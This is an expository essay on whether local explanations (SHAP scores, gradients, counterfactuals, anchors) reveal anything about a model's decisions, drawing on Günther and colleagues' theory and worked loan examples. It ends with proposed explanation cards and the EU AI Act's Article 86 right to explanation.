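Still, the score describes that term at only one value. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example cos(2πx_1) + sin(2πx_2). At x_1 = 1/4 the cosine is 0, which is also its average over a full period, so feature 1 gets a SHAP score of 0 even though the function depends on it strongly. The paper recommends checking whether a feature's score varies across the whole population before concluding that the model does not use it.

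If each term can be a tree of unlimited depth, the scores are uninformative. Günther and colleagues change only the first term, say the income term. They keep its value the same around the applicant's income. Around each sampled person's income, they set it to whatever value brings that person's total to the required label. Everywhere else, they set it to a constant that restores the term's average. The income term can rise and fall any number of times between $50,000 and $60,000 and still give the applicant her score of −0.05, so she can't infer from that score that a higher income would help.

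The proof does not check that the total stays between −1 and 1. Suppose a sampled person's other terms add up to −0.5 and her label is +1. The income term then has to be 1.5 at her income, so somebody with the same income whose other terms add up to 0.5 would score 2. Changing all the terms together fixes this. Each term takes its highest value at the people labelled +1 and its lowest at those labelled −1, with the highest values adding up to 1 and the lowest to −1. Anyone whose features each match some sampled person's then scores between −1 and 1. As before, constants elsewhere restore the averages. The result seems to hold apart from extreme cases like the mean of 1 above.

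### Inputs that never occur

All the SHAP constructions so far used very flexible functions. When features depend on each other, SHAP can fail even for a much smaller class of functions, because the usual version evaluates f at combinations of features that no real person has.

Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal. Suppose a bank records the rank of each applicant's yearly income and the rank of her monthly income, which are the same number. Dividing each rank into ten equal ranges gives a grid of 100 cells, and the score is constant within each cell. All real applicants are in the ten cells on the diagonal. Suppose also that the receiver already knows the mean score is 0, because SHAP would otherwise reveal it.

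To compute the applicant's scores, SHAP combines her yearly income with other people's monthly incomes, and her monthly income with their yearly incomes. All the cells it uses are empty except her own. For any function g in F_predict, we can replace its values in these empty cells with those of a function in F_explain. The resulting function has the required SHAP scores and gives the same output as g for every real person, so the scores are uninformative for every n.

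If the applicant scores −0.2, her two SHAP scores must add up to −0.2. But nine of the ten cells in her row and nine of the ten in her column are empty, and the bank can fill each with any value between −1 and 1. Depending on the values it chooses, the SHAP score for yearly income can be anything from −1.0 to 0.8, without changing any real person's score.

The less common version of SHAP, which draws the remaining features conditionally on the fixed ones, avoids the empty cells but does no better here. Her yearly income determines her monthly income, so each feature always gets half of her score, −0.1. She could have worked that out from the prediction and the known mean. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) proves that the two versions agree when the features are independent.

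*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) takes this further with an example whose data lie on a ring in the plane. It uses a linear program to set a function's values off the ring so that feature 1 has a SHAP score of exactly 0 at every point on the ring, even though the function depends on feature 1 there. Someone who collected the explanations for every real data point would see only zeros for feature 1 and might drop it from the model.

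### What the proofs assume

The theorems assume that the provider computes every average exactly. In practice, software estimates SHAP scores from a limited number of model evaluations, but the estimates are uninformative too. Each depends on f at finitely many inputs, and a flexible function can fit both the values at those inputs and a random sample. Using their own criterion for a sound attribution, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) find in *Regional Explanations* that SHAP and LIME do not reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features.

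The proofs also assume an honest provider, who reports what the algorithm produced, so the negative results apply to a developer debugging her own model as much as to a bank that wants to hide something. A receiver who distrusts the bank must also check whether the explanation is genuine. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study auditors who pool decisions and explanations and test them for consistency, and they prove bounds on how many queries such an audit takes.

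The sample must be finite, but it can be any size. Even if it included every adult in the country, a deep enough tree would still fit any labels for them. However, the altered function depends on the sample, and no single function works for every sample.

The most important assumption for SHAP is that the features have a density, so that exact matches have probability zero. A person is in D for SHAP if they match the applicant on even one feature, whereas a counterfactual or a gradient runs into trouble only if a sampled person matches one particular input on every feature, which is rare in a detailed record. If a bank records five independent yes-or-no answers, each equally common, only one person in 32 differs from the applicant on all five, and the other 97% are in D.

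The published proof then no longer applies, but one can often repair it. Suppose the bank also records a continuous feature, such as income, that is independent of the answers. After changing the score in a small box around a sampled person, one can offset the change among people who gave the same five answers but have a different income, so every average that SHAP uses stays the same. This repair is not available if all the features are yes-or-no answers. With d questions there are only 2^d kinds of people, and once a sample contains all of them, their labels determine the mean. Most possible sets of labels would contradict the mean that the SHAP scores reveal, so the negative result fails even though the receiver has not restricted the function.

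## Which restrictions on the model make the same explanations informative?

When features are continuous, an explanation is usually informative only if the function class is restricted. Günther and colleagues prove that a suitable restriction makes gradients, counterfactuals, SHAP scores and imperfect anchors informative.

To prove this, they look for an event A (a set of samples and labels with positive probability) on which the best function in F_predict fits better than the best one in F_explain. This is enough if both complexities are finite, but the drop in complexity may be tiny because A can be very unlikely.

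Linear functions with bounded weights are the simplest case. Once the receiver has the gradient, only one function remains possible. Let A be the event that everyone in the sample lies on the uphill side of the applicant and has the label +1. (If the gradient is zero, there is no uphill side, but any fixed direction works.) A slightly steeper function through the same point belongs to F_predict and scores higher on every such sample. A bank with a linear formula could report only the largest weight and its feature, say 0.02 for balance, and the explanation would still be informative.

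### How far a gradient reaches

If the gradient can change, but only slowly, its value at x0 still limits f nearby. To see how tightly, walk in a straight line from x0 to another input y at distance r. After a fraction t of the way, the distance covered is tr, so the gradient there differs from ∇f(x0) by at most βtr. The total change in f is the integral of the slope along the walk:

f(y) − f(x0) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x0 + t(y − x0)) · (y − x0) dt.

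With a constant gradient, this would equal ∇f(x0) · (y − x0). The error from treating it as constant is at most the integral of βtr × r for t from 0 to 1, which is βr²/2. Therefore

|f(y) − f(x0) − ∇f(x0) · (y − x0)| ≤ (β/2)‖y − x0‖².

At a distance of 0.1, the gradient predicts f to within 0.005 if β = 1 but only to within 0.5 if β = 100.

How much this helps depends on what the receiver already knew. Suppose there is one feature and she knows that the slope is always between −1 and 1. From the prediction alone, she can place the value of f at distance 0.1 in an interval of width 0.2. If β = 1, learning that the gradient is 0.3 shrinks the interval to a width of 0.01. If β = 100, the error bound of 0.5 is weaker than what she already knew. The gradient still helps slightly, because the slope can't change from 0.3 to 1 or −1 immediately, but the width only shrinks to about 0.189.

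Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for functions with a bound on the size of the gradient and a bound β on how fast it changes. Their proof uses a function h that gives the applicant the same score as f but has a different gradient. It considers people very close to her, in a direction in which h rises faster than f, and labels them all +1. At distance r from her, h exceeds f by an amount roughly proportional to r. Functions in F_explain have the same gradient as f at the applicant, so the bound β lets them exceed f by at most an amount proportional to r². If the people are close enough, h therefore fits the labels better than any function in F_explain. For h, the proof uses 2f(x0) − f, whose gradient is the reverse of f's, or a sloping linear function if the gradient of f is zero.

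**Polynomials.** Bounding a polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients also bounds its curvature, provided the data lie in a bounded region. For one feature between 0 and 1, the second derivative of x^k is at most k(k − 1). If the degree is at most 10 and no coefficient exceeds M in size, summing these bounds gives β = 330M. If the degree could be anything, no single β would bound the curvature of every polynomial.

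Günther and colleagues conclude that gradients are informative for these polynomials because the polynomials are a subset of a class for which gradients are informative. This does not always follow, since a subset may be too small to contain another function with the same prediction but a different gradient. For example, among the lines a + bx with a and b between −1 and 1, only 1 + x has the value 1.5 at x = 0.5. A receiver who gets that prediction knows the whole function before she gets the gradient. The result can fail in this way only if the prediction is the highest or lowest that the class allows at that input.

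### Why a limit on the slope is not enough

Günther and colleagues first considered bounding only the size of the gradient, but found this was not enough. Suppose again that the slope is always between −1 and 1, and the bank reports a gradient of −1 at x = 0.5. The function could fall for a distance of 0.0001, turn around, and climb with slope 1 after that. To the right of the turn, it would be only 0.0002 below a function that had climbed with slope 1 from x = 0.5. Rounding off the turn keeps the function differentiable, and a shorter fall can make the gap as small as we like.

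F_explain can therefore come arbitrarily close to any labels that F_predict can fit, and the two complexities are equal. Explanations are uninformative for the nearly straight lines with tiny wiggles for the same reason. A curvature bound β prevents this, because a function can turn around within such a short distance only if β is very large.

For functions made of straight pieces, the location of the bends matters as well as their sharpness. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative if the receiver knows where each piece begins and ends, because the prediction and gradient then determine f on the whole piece around x0. If the pieces could be anywhere and of any size, the piece around x0 might contain nobody else's data point.

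### A counterfactual uses up a leaf

A bound on the depth of a tree limits how often the decision can change, but not how abruptly. With one feature, a tree of depth K divides the line into at most 2^K intervals, so the decision changes at most 2^K − 1 times. If the tree refuses x0 and approves the counterfactual x_C, at least one of these changes lies between them. At most 2^K − 2 changes can then lie elsewhere, which is none for K = 1, two for K = 2 and 1,022 for K = 10.

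Suppose K = 1 and a feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The bank refuses an applicant at 0.3 and tells her that it would have approved her at 0.1. The tree has only one split, which must lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the bank approves everyone below 0.1 and refuses everyone above 0.3. The counterfactual therefore lets her infer the decision for 80% of the population. Before she received it, she could not infer anyone else's decision. If the tree's scores are −1 and +1, the complexity R_1 falls from 1 to 0.2.

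With K = 2, the same counterfactual doesn't determine anyone else's decision, because the tree has two changes left, which are enough to give any one other person either decision. The counterfactual only rules out certain combinations of decisions. Suppose we sample three people at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the coins assign them "approve", "refuse" and "approve". Starting from the refusal at 0.3, fitting these labels takes three changes, the most the tree can make. But the approval at 0.1 requires a fourth, so no tree in F_explain can fit them.

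Günther and colleagues prove that for trees of depth K, with any number of features, a weak counterfactual is informative if n is at least 2^K − 1. They line up 2^K − 1 boxes leading away from x0 on the side opposite the counterfactual, put at least one sampled person in each, and alternate the labels from box to box. Each leaf is also a box, so if two lined-up boxes with the same label shared a leaf, that leaf would also contain a box between them with the other label. The tree therefore needs one leaf for x0 and one for each box, which uses all 2^K of its leaves. The counterfactual must then share a leaf with x0 and get the same decision, which contradicts the explanation.

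The theorem states that a sample of 2^K − 1 people is sufficient, and a sample of that size is also necessary. A smaller sample, together with x0 and x_C, contains at most 2^K points, and a tree of depth K can put each point in its own leaf by splitting on a single feature in which x0 and x_C differ. The required sample is 7 people for depth 3, 1,023 for depth 10, and 1,048,575 for depth 20.

### A counterfactual with a margin

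If the score function f has Lipschitz constant L, a counterfactual x_C determines the decisions in a ball around it. The score changes by at most L times the distance, so everyone within |f(x_C)|/L of x_C gets the same decision as x_C. Günther and colleagues use this to prove that a weak counterfactual is informative for every n if the bank also reports the counterfactual's score. The event A is that all the sampled people fall inside the ball and have the opposite label from x_C. No function in F_explain gives any of them that label, but the constant function f(x0), which belongs to F_predict, gives it to all of them.

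The formula also shows that the smallest change that flips the decision, though the easiest to make, gives the least assurance about other inputs. In the loan example, a balance of $14,000 gives a score of exactly 0, so the radius is 0, and the applicant cannot be sure that a slightly larger balance would also get her the loan. If the bank had instead suggested $19,000, the score would be 0.50 + 0.38 − 0.78 = 0.10. If she knows that L is at most 0.04 per thousand dollars, the radius is $2,500, so any balance from $16,500 to $21,500 is certain to get her the loan as long as her age and income stay the same.

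If the bank reported the approval but not the score, she would have no such guarantee, since the score at x_C might be barely above the threshold. The explanation would still be informative by the formal definition, because she could rule out scores far below 0 for people very close to x_C. Before she received the counterfactual, she could not rule out that the bank's function gave everybody −0.20.

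### Means that a small tree cannot adjust

SHAP scores are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth because such a tree can fit the sample in tiny boxes and restore the mean elsewhere. A shallow tree may have too few leaves to do this.

With one feature, the SHAP score is f(x0) − E[f(X)], so it reveals the mean. Suppose a tree with a single split and scores of −1 and +1 refuses the applicant at 0.3, and her SHAP score is −0.4. The mean is then −0.6, so the bank approves 20% of the population. Only two single-split trees approve that share and refuse her. One approves everyone below 0.2, and the other approves everyone above 0.8. Both trees refuse everyone between 0.2 and 0.8, so the bank must too, and R_1 falls from 1 to 0.4.

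Günther and colleagues extend this to every depth K and any number of features, for sufficiently large n. In their proof, they place the sampled people close to the applicant and label them so that a tree needs all its leaves to fit them. Every split then lies close to her, and most of the population falls into leaves whose values the sample has already determined. This forces the mean above zero when the SHAP scores require it to be zero or below, or the other way round. The construction uses one person in each of 2^(d−1) small boxes around the applicant, plus the people needed to use up the other leaves. With 20 features, the boxes alone require 524,288 people.

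A shorter argument works for large n. Learning theory guarantees that if the sample is large enough, with high probability the average score over the sample is close to the population mean for all trees of depth K at once. If every coin comes up "approve" for such a sample, the value to maximise is the sample average. Within F_explain, this average cannot be much above the mean known from the SHAP scores, but F_predict may contain a tree with a higher mean. If F_predict has no such tree, the same argument works with "refuse" and a tree with a lower mean.

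This argument does not apply to deep trees. A deep tree can approve every person in a sample of 4,000 with hardly any effect on its mean, so the sample average is not a reliable estimate of the mean. The argument also covers Lipschitz functions with bounded scores on a bounded data space, because the sample average is close to the mean for all such functions at once.

**Known grids.** A class can be flexible and still make SHAP informative. Suppose the receiver knows that the bank divides each of d features into k equal ranges and assigns a constant score to each of the k^d cells. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are informative if the sample size n is at least k^d − 1 and people can fall into every cell. A sample with a person in every cell except the applicant's determines the whole function and therefore its mean, and most possible labels for that sample give a mean that conflicts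 with the SHAP scores.

If four cells are equally common, an applicant in one of them scores −0.2, and the SHAP scores imply a mean of 0.1, then the scores of the other three cells must add up to 0.6, so they can't all be 1. Two sampled people are enough in this case, because if two of those cells scored 1, the third would have to score −1.4, which isn't possible. With ten features, each divided into ten ranges, however, the theorem requires almost ten billion people.

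**Imperfect anchors.** An imperfect anchor fixes the share of exceptions inside a box instead of the mean over everybody. Suppose the applicant at 0.3 gets the anchor "between 0.2 and 0.6" with precision 0.9, and she knows that the tree has one split. The exceptions make up a tenth of the box, and one split can only put them at one end. The bank therefore approves either everyone above 0.56 or everyone below 0.24. In both cases it refuses everyone between 0.24 and 0.56, which is 80% of the people in the box. A deep tree could have scattered the same share of exceptions over any sampled people in the box. Günther and colleagues prove that, for every fixed depth, an imperfect anchor is informative if n is large enough.

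### The restriction has to match the explanation

A model can be "simple" in several ways, and which one is useful depends on the explanation. A Lipschitz bound makes counterfactuals informative but not gradients. A bound on a tree's depth has the same effect, but for a different reason, which is that a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere at any depth.

| What the receiver knows | Gradient | Weak counterfactual | SHAP scores |
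|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant at most L | Not informative | Informative | Informative for large n |
| Bounded slope and curvature | Informative | Informative | Informative for large n |
| Tree depth at most K | Not informative | Informative for n ≥ 2^K − 1 | Informative for large n |

The averaging argument above gives the SHAP entries in the first two rows, assuming bounded scores. Günther and colleagues prove the SHAP entry for trees. None of the entries cover extreme cases such as the line 1 + x.

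That line also shows that a class can be too small for the explanation to be informative. If a bank uses a single feature and publishes its mean score, an applicant can calculate her SHAP score from the prediction, so the explanation adds no information.

So a bank that wants to give informative explanations has to disclose a property of its model that suits the kind of explanation it gives. Just calling the model simple is not enough. For example, an applicant who gets a gradient has little use for the depth of a decision tree.

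### What earlier recovery results add

Before this theory existed, researchers tested explanation methods on simple models, usually by checking whether the method recovers the model's coefficients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) does this for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features. On a linear function, both give explanations proportional to its weights. The paper describes this as a sanity check, since explaining one set of weights with another may seem unnecessary.

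LIME itself passes a similar check. Its standard version for tabular data divides each feature's values into four ranges, and its linear model uses only whether a perturbed copy falls into the same range as the applicant. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, prove that for a linear function, the resulting coefficients are close to multiples of the true slopes if LIME draws enough copies. But the multiple differs between features and depends on the bandwidth, which controls how quickly LIME discounts distant copies.

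They tested this on the function 10x_1 − 10x_2, with eight other features that had no effect. At a bandwidth of 1, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 for the first two features and about 0 for the rest. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished too. A coefficient vanishes when the feature's weighted average is the same inside the applicant's range as outside it, so being in the range makes no difference to the average score.

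A receiver who knows that the function is linear and knows LIME's settings can calculate the multiples, here 1.14 and 0.41, and divide the coefficients by them to get the slopes. At the critical bandwidth, she can't do this for the second feature, because its coefficient would be 0 whatever its slope.

Garreau and von Luxburg expect that a bound on the second derivatives near the applicant could replace exact linearity if the bandwidth is not too large. This is essentially the restriction that makes gradients informative. For functions that are constant on boxes, such as trees, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) finds artefacts that can make LIME's explanations misleading. A receiver who interpreted LIME's coefficients as slopes would therefore be worse off with a tree, even a shallow one, than with a smooth function.

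Han and colleagues proposed a general principle for choosing a method, based on whether it can recover the model. If the model belongs to the class of simple functions that the method fits, the method should return the model itself under some setting of its noise. They tested this on a linear regression that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country. Gradients and SmoothGrad recovered the weights. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients failed because they returned each weight multiplied by the country's value for that feature.

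This recovery failure concerns the output's form and hardly matters for informativeness, which depends on what an ideal receiver can work out from the output. A receiver who knows the feature values can divide the output by them to get the weights, except where a value is 0.

In another example from Han and colleagues, the loss is more serious. Their function is a sum of sine waves, one for each feature, with unknown frequencies w_i. The versions of LIME and SHAP they study replace some features with 0 and leave the others unchanged. If each w_i times the applicant's value for that feature is a multiple of π, each sine is 0 whether its feature is kept or replaced, so the method records only zeros. Infinitely many frequencies would produce the same zeros. But if the receiver knows that each frequency is less than π divided by the size of the applicant's value for that feature, every w_i must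 be 0. As with gradients, limiting how fast the function can oscillate makes the explanation informative.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, for linear functions with independent features, SHAP recovers each term up to a constant. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) extends this result to all additive models without interactions and, for the usual version of SHAP, to dependent features. Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on US census data about travel and computed SHAP scores with the standard software. For the feature they plotted, the scores lay almost exactly on the curve of the corresponding term.

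When features interact, SHAP splits each joint effect equally among the features involved, so different functions can produce the same SHAP scores. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model is either their product x_1x_2 or their average (x_1 + x_2)/2. For an applicant with both features at +1, either model outputs 1 and each feature's SHAP score is 0.5. For an applicant with both features at −1, the product is 1 and the average is −1. An applicant who knows that the model is additive can rule out the product, but she cannot learn from her SHAP scores alone that it is additive.

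Knowing that the model is additive is still not enough if each term can be a deep tree. The recovery theorem applies when someone computes SHAP scores for many people and plots them, as Bordt and von Luxburg did, but each applicant receives only one point on each curve. That point doesn't determine the rest of a deep tree's curve, but it does determine a linear term unless the applicant's value is exactly average, in which case the score is 0 for any weight. Our applicant's income score is −0.05 and her income is $5,000 below the average, so if the income term is linear, its weight must be 0.01 per thousand dollars.

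## What can be added to an explanation when the model is not restricted?

Günther and colleagues prove that an explanation can be informative even for trees of unlimited depth or for all continuous functions. The explanation must guarantee something about a region of the input space that a randomly drawn person has a positive chance of falling into. For example, a bank that decides with a large forest can make such a guarantee, even though it cannot truthfully tell applicants that its model is a shallow tree or a slowly varying function.

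### Guarantees about a region

A perfect anchor is such a guarantee. Suppose the bank could be using a tree of any depth that outputs −1 for a refusal and +1 for an approval, and it guarantees that it refuses everyone in a box that holds 10% of the population. The trees that satisfy this guarantee can still match any coin flips for people outside the box. Inside the box they all output −1, which matches the coin half of the time and so contributes 0 on average. The complexity therefore falls from 1 to 0.9 for any sample size, and for these trees the fall always equals the anchor's coverage. If the anchor's precision were 0.9999 instead of 1, the complexity would not fall at all.

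A strong counterfactual also describes the region closer to the applicant than the counterfactual. In the example with ten income bins, if the bank guarantees that bin 7 is the nearest approved bin to the applicant's bin 4, only bins 1, 8, 9 and 10 are still open. That leaves 16 rules and lowers R_1 to 0.4, half its value after the bare counterfactual.

With 1,000 bins, a refusal in bin 400 and the nearest approval in bin 700, the bank must refuse everyone in bins 101 through 699. That leaves 400 bins open, so R_1 is again 0.4, compared with 0.998 for the bare counterfactual. The gain does not vanish as the bins get finer, so the result carries over to continuous features.

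But apart from bin 7 itself, every decision that the guarantee settles is a refusal. The applicant learns which raises would not be enough, but she still can't tell whether an income in bin 8 would get her the loan.

The region may also be tiny. Suppose the features are independent and each is measured by rank from 0 to 1. If the guarantee covers everyone within 0.1 of the applicant on every feature, and she is not near either end of any ranking, the region contains 20% of the population with one feature, 0.8% with three, and about one person in ten million with ten. All of these guarantees count as informative, since the theorem only requires the region's probability to be above zero.

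**Locally stable gradients.** The provider can also add a guarantee to a gradient by stating a radius r and a rate δ such that, between any two inputs within r of the applicant, the gradient changes by at most δ times the distance between them. This is a curvature bound that only has to hold inside a ball. Suppose again that there is one feature, the slope is between −1 and 1, and the reported gradient is 0.3, and let r = 0.1 and δ = 1. Inside the ball, the gradient is as useful as it was under a curvature bound of 1 for the whole function. At a distance of 0.5, which is outside the ball, the receiver can only narrow the function's value to an interval of width 0.81, compared with 1 without the guarantee.

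Günther and colleagues prove that, for differentiable functions with a known bound on the slope, locally stable gradients are informative but a gradient alone is not. The bound on the slope keeps the complexity finite. A bound on the scores would work equally well, and scores that are probabilities are always bounded.

### What it costs to prove a guarantee

The usual software for anchors estimates precision by sampling, which can't establish that precision is exactly 1. If 10,000 people drawn at random from a box all get a refusal, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.03% of the box. This helps predict the decision for a new person in the box, but it doesn't rule out exceptions.

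A search can guarantee a strong counterfactual at least for a single decision tree, although Günther and colleagues write that practical searches never do. Each leaf is a box, so one can calculate the distance from the applicant to every leaf with the other decision and take the smallest. One can check a proposed anchor by looking for a leaf with the other decision that overlaps the anchor's box.

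Forests are harder, because the decision depends on the sum of many trees' outputs. Finding out whether a forest approves anybody can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one must determine whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". For each clause, we can build a tree of depth 3 that outputs 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. If there are m clauses and the bank lends only when the trees' outputs add up to m, the bank approves somebody exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No known algorithm solves every such puzzle in time that grows only polynomially with its size. A small neural network can imitate each of these trees on yes-or-no features, so the worst case is just as hard for networks.

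The worst case need not be typical, and a bank can often prove a guarantee without an exact answer. It can add up the highest output that each tree reaches inside the box. If the total is below the threshold, the forest refuses everyone there. But the total can reach the threshold even when the forest refuses everyone. Suppose the threshold is 0, one tree outputs −0.3 for balances up to $5,000 and 0.2 above that, and another outputs 0.2 up to $5,000 and −0.3 above. Everyone's sum is −0.1, but the two highest outputs add up to 0.4, so the bound doesn't show that everyone is refused. Cutting the box at $5,000 fixes this, because the bound is then −0.1 in each part. With hundreds of trees, the number of pieces can grow exponentially before the bounds are tight enough.

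A bank can always make the proof easier by choosing a smaller box, but then the guarantee covers fewer people.

### Cards for counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues apply these results in their proposal for explanation cards. A card combines the output of an ordinary explanation algorithm with guarantees about where the explanation holds and plain-language instructions on what the reader may conclude. The provider, not the applicant, has to work out what follows from the explanation. Software can fill in most of the text from a template.

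For counterfactuals, they start from what a loan applicant would naturally assume:

- **Monotonicity:** if the suggested balance is enough, a higher one is enough too.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** there is a box around the suggested input in which the bank approves everybody, so the advice survives small changes in other features, such as getting two years older.
- **Stability around the input:** there is a box around the applicant in which the bank refuses everybody but would approve each of them after the same change.

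Under the linear formula used earlier, 0.01 × income + 0.02 × balance − 0.78, with income and balance in thousands of dollars, the advice to raise the balance to $14,000 is not stable, because the bank refuses any slightly lower balance. The advice to raise it to $19,000 is stable. An example of such a box is an income of at least $46,000 and a balance of at least $16,000, at any age. The bank could guarantee a loan to anyone in this box, since the lowest score in it is 0.46 + 0.32 − 0.78 = 0.

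The bank could also tell the applicant about people like her. Anyone with an income between $45,000 and $55,000 and a balance between $1,500 and $11,500 is refused now but would get the loan with $15,000 more in the account. A strong counterfactual does not include this information about other people's best course of action.

Günther and colleagues prove that, for the class of all continuous functions with values between 0 and 1, a counterfactual is informative if it has either kind of stability and uninformative if it has neither. For a continuous function, however, a stable box of some size exists around any counterfactual that scores strictly above the threshold. That box could be too small to contain anybody else, so knowing only that it exists does not help the applicant fit a sample. The bank therefore has to report where the box ends.

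Monotonicity alone does not help either. If the bank guarantees only that every balance above $14,000 is enough while income and age stay exactly the same, the guarantee covers a single line through the input space, and a randomly drawn person has zero chance of being on it. The proof needs at least two features. If income were the only feature, the guarantee would cover everybody above a certain income, and monotonicity would be very informative.

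The main example is a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, a set of loan records with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM). The bank refuses an applicant because she has no savings and advises her to open a savings account with 100 DM. According to the card, the advice holds as long as her savings are above 100 DM and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other credits make no difference, but changes in other features, such as her job or number of financial dependents, may alter the decision. The card also describes similar applicants who get the same refusal and advice, namely those younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings.

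These regions require very little computation because the model is a single tree. A standard search program generates the counterfactual, and the leaf that contains it is the stable box. To find the box around the applicant, Günther and colleagues shift that leaf back by the suggested change and take its overlap with the applicant's own leaf.

Using a leaf as the region is cautious. If the applicant opened a checking account, she would move to another leaf, which might also approve her. The card also doesn't list age among the conditions for the advice. Age comes under the general warning about other features, so she can't tell whether turning 27 before she reapplies would lose her the loan. Whether the advice would still hold when she was a few years older was one of the questions that motivated the proposal.

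Another card shows how useful the conditions can be. A tree of depth 10, trained on census data from California, predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The counterfactual is a master's degree and 32 hours. The card guarantees the better prediction for 32 hours or more, but only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's degree. A reader who saw only the counterfactual would probably have assumed that a doctorate was at least as good.

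### Cards for SHAP

SHAP scores can also come with a guarantee. The provider names a region U around the applicant and a tolerance for each feature, and guarantees that no feature's score changes by more than its tolerance inside U. Since the SHAP scores and the mean add up to the prediction, the prediction can change by at most the sum of the tolerances. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores with this guarantee are informative for all trees or all continuous functions with values between 0 and 1, provided that U has positive probability and the sum of the tolerances is less than f(x0) or 1 − f(x0).

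This condition is easy to meet. If the score is 0.9 and the tolerances add up to 0.85, the explanation is informative, even though people in the region could score anything from 0.05 to 1. The proof also doesn't use the SHAP scores themselves, only the resulting limit on the prediction. By this argument, a bank that guaranteed the same limit without giving SHAP scores would be just as informative.

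In one example, a doctor wants to understand why a model predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age. In a plot of all patients' age scores against their age, those around 43 mostly score between −0.3 and −0.1, and the scores rise with age. The doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older.

That conclusion can be wrong. In a plot of one patient and his 50 nearest neighbours, the age scores from a model of 100 boosted trees of depth 3 rose with age, but the model's prediction for the patient fell as his age increased. The plot shows only the score for age, and a change in age can also change the scores of other features. The score for chest pain during exercise ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among the patients in the plot who had it. A random forest with 100 trees of unlimited depth did worse, giving age scores with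 opposite signs to patients of nearly the same age.

Reading the plot as a prediction is safe if the model is additive, and approximately safe if it is nearly additive within the region. Günther and colleagues measure this by how much a feature's SHAP score varies among people in U who have the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most ε for each of the d features, some additive model has a mean squared error of at most d²ε in U. The factor is d² because the errors in all d scores may add up instead of cancelling. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.1.

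The card shows the SHAP scores of the patient and his 50 nearest neighbours, with a curve fitted to them. It also has two dotted lines. To draw them, the software varies each neighbour's age while keeping his other features fixed, records how the prediction changes, and plots the highest and lowest results. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to the effect of age. If they are far apart, as for the boosted trees above, the card includes a warning against reading it this way.

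Unlike the counterfactual card, this one does not prove anything about the region. The lines account for only the 50 neighbours, so a new patient who falls between those neighbours may lie outside the lines. The region is also less local than it sounds, since on the full card that Günther and colleagues print, it contains men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure from 112 to 160.

Günther and colleagues give no figures on how often a provider could offer a region large enough to be useful. Both of their counterfactual cards are for single trees, although they use a forest of 20 trees to illustrate how the usual assumptions fail. They also leave testing whether cards prevent misunderstandings to future work. They do cite one encouraging finding, from VanNostrand and colleagues (2024), that people understand counterfactual regions more easily than single points.

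### What Article 86 requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer, here the bank, rather than from the company that built the model. The right covers decisions based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, except for critical infrastructure (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Credit assessment is on that list, as the National Law Review notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

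It is less clear when the right applies. The original *EU AI Act* set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the duties that follow from them, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. The right is in Article 86, in a chapter the postponement does not mention. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, points out that the amendment leaves unchanged any date it does not specifically address. On a literal reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But a bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the right has nothing to apply to before December 2027.

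Many existing models may remain exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On that wording, a private bank could keep using an old scoring model and never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

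Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may do so for decisions made entirely by machine. Citing the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet*, Günther and colleagues say that the GDPR requires some form of explanation for these decisions. A commentary published by the research programme AlgoSoc shortly before the Act's adoption concedes that this overlap makes the new right's added value questionable, but argues that the right can still help to protect individuals.

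### Would a bare explanation be enough?

Günther and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form could be appropriate under the Act. They argue that nobody can deduce anything tangible from these explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable, and that legislators surely did not intend explanations this uninformative.

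The wording of Article 86 allows a different answer, because it requires the main elements of the decision taken, not a way to predict other decisions. A bank could argue that "your balance counted most against you" names a main element, even if the applicant can't infer from it what a higher balance would do. Whether this is enough depends on the purpose of the right. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), holds that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To show that a refusal was discriminatory or mistaken, an applicant usually has to know how the model would have treated somebody else, which an uninformative explanation doesn't reveal.

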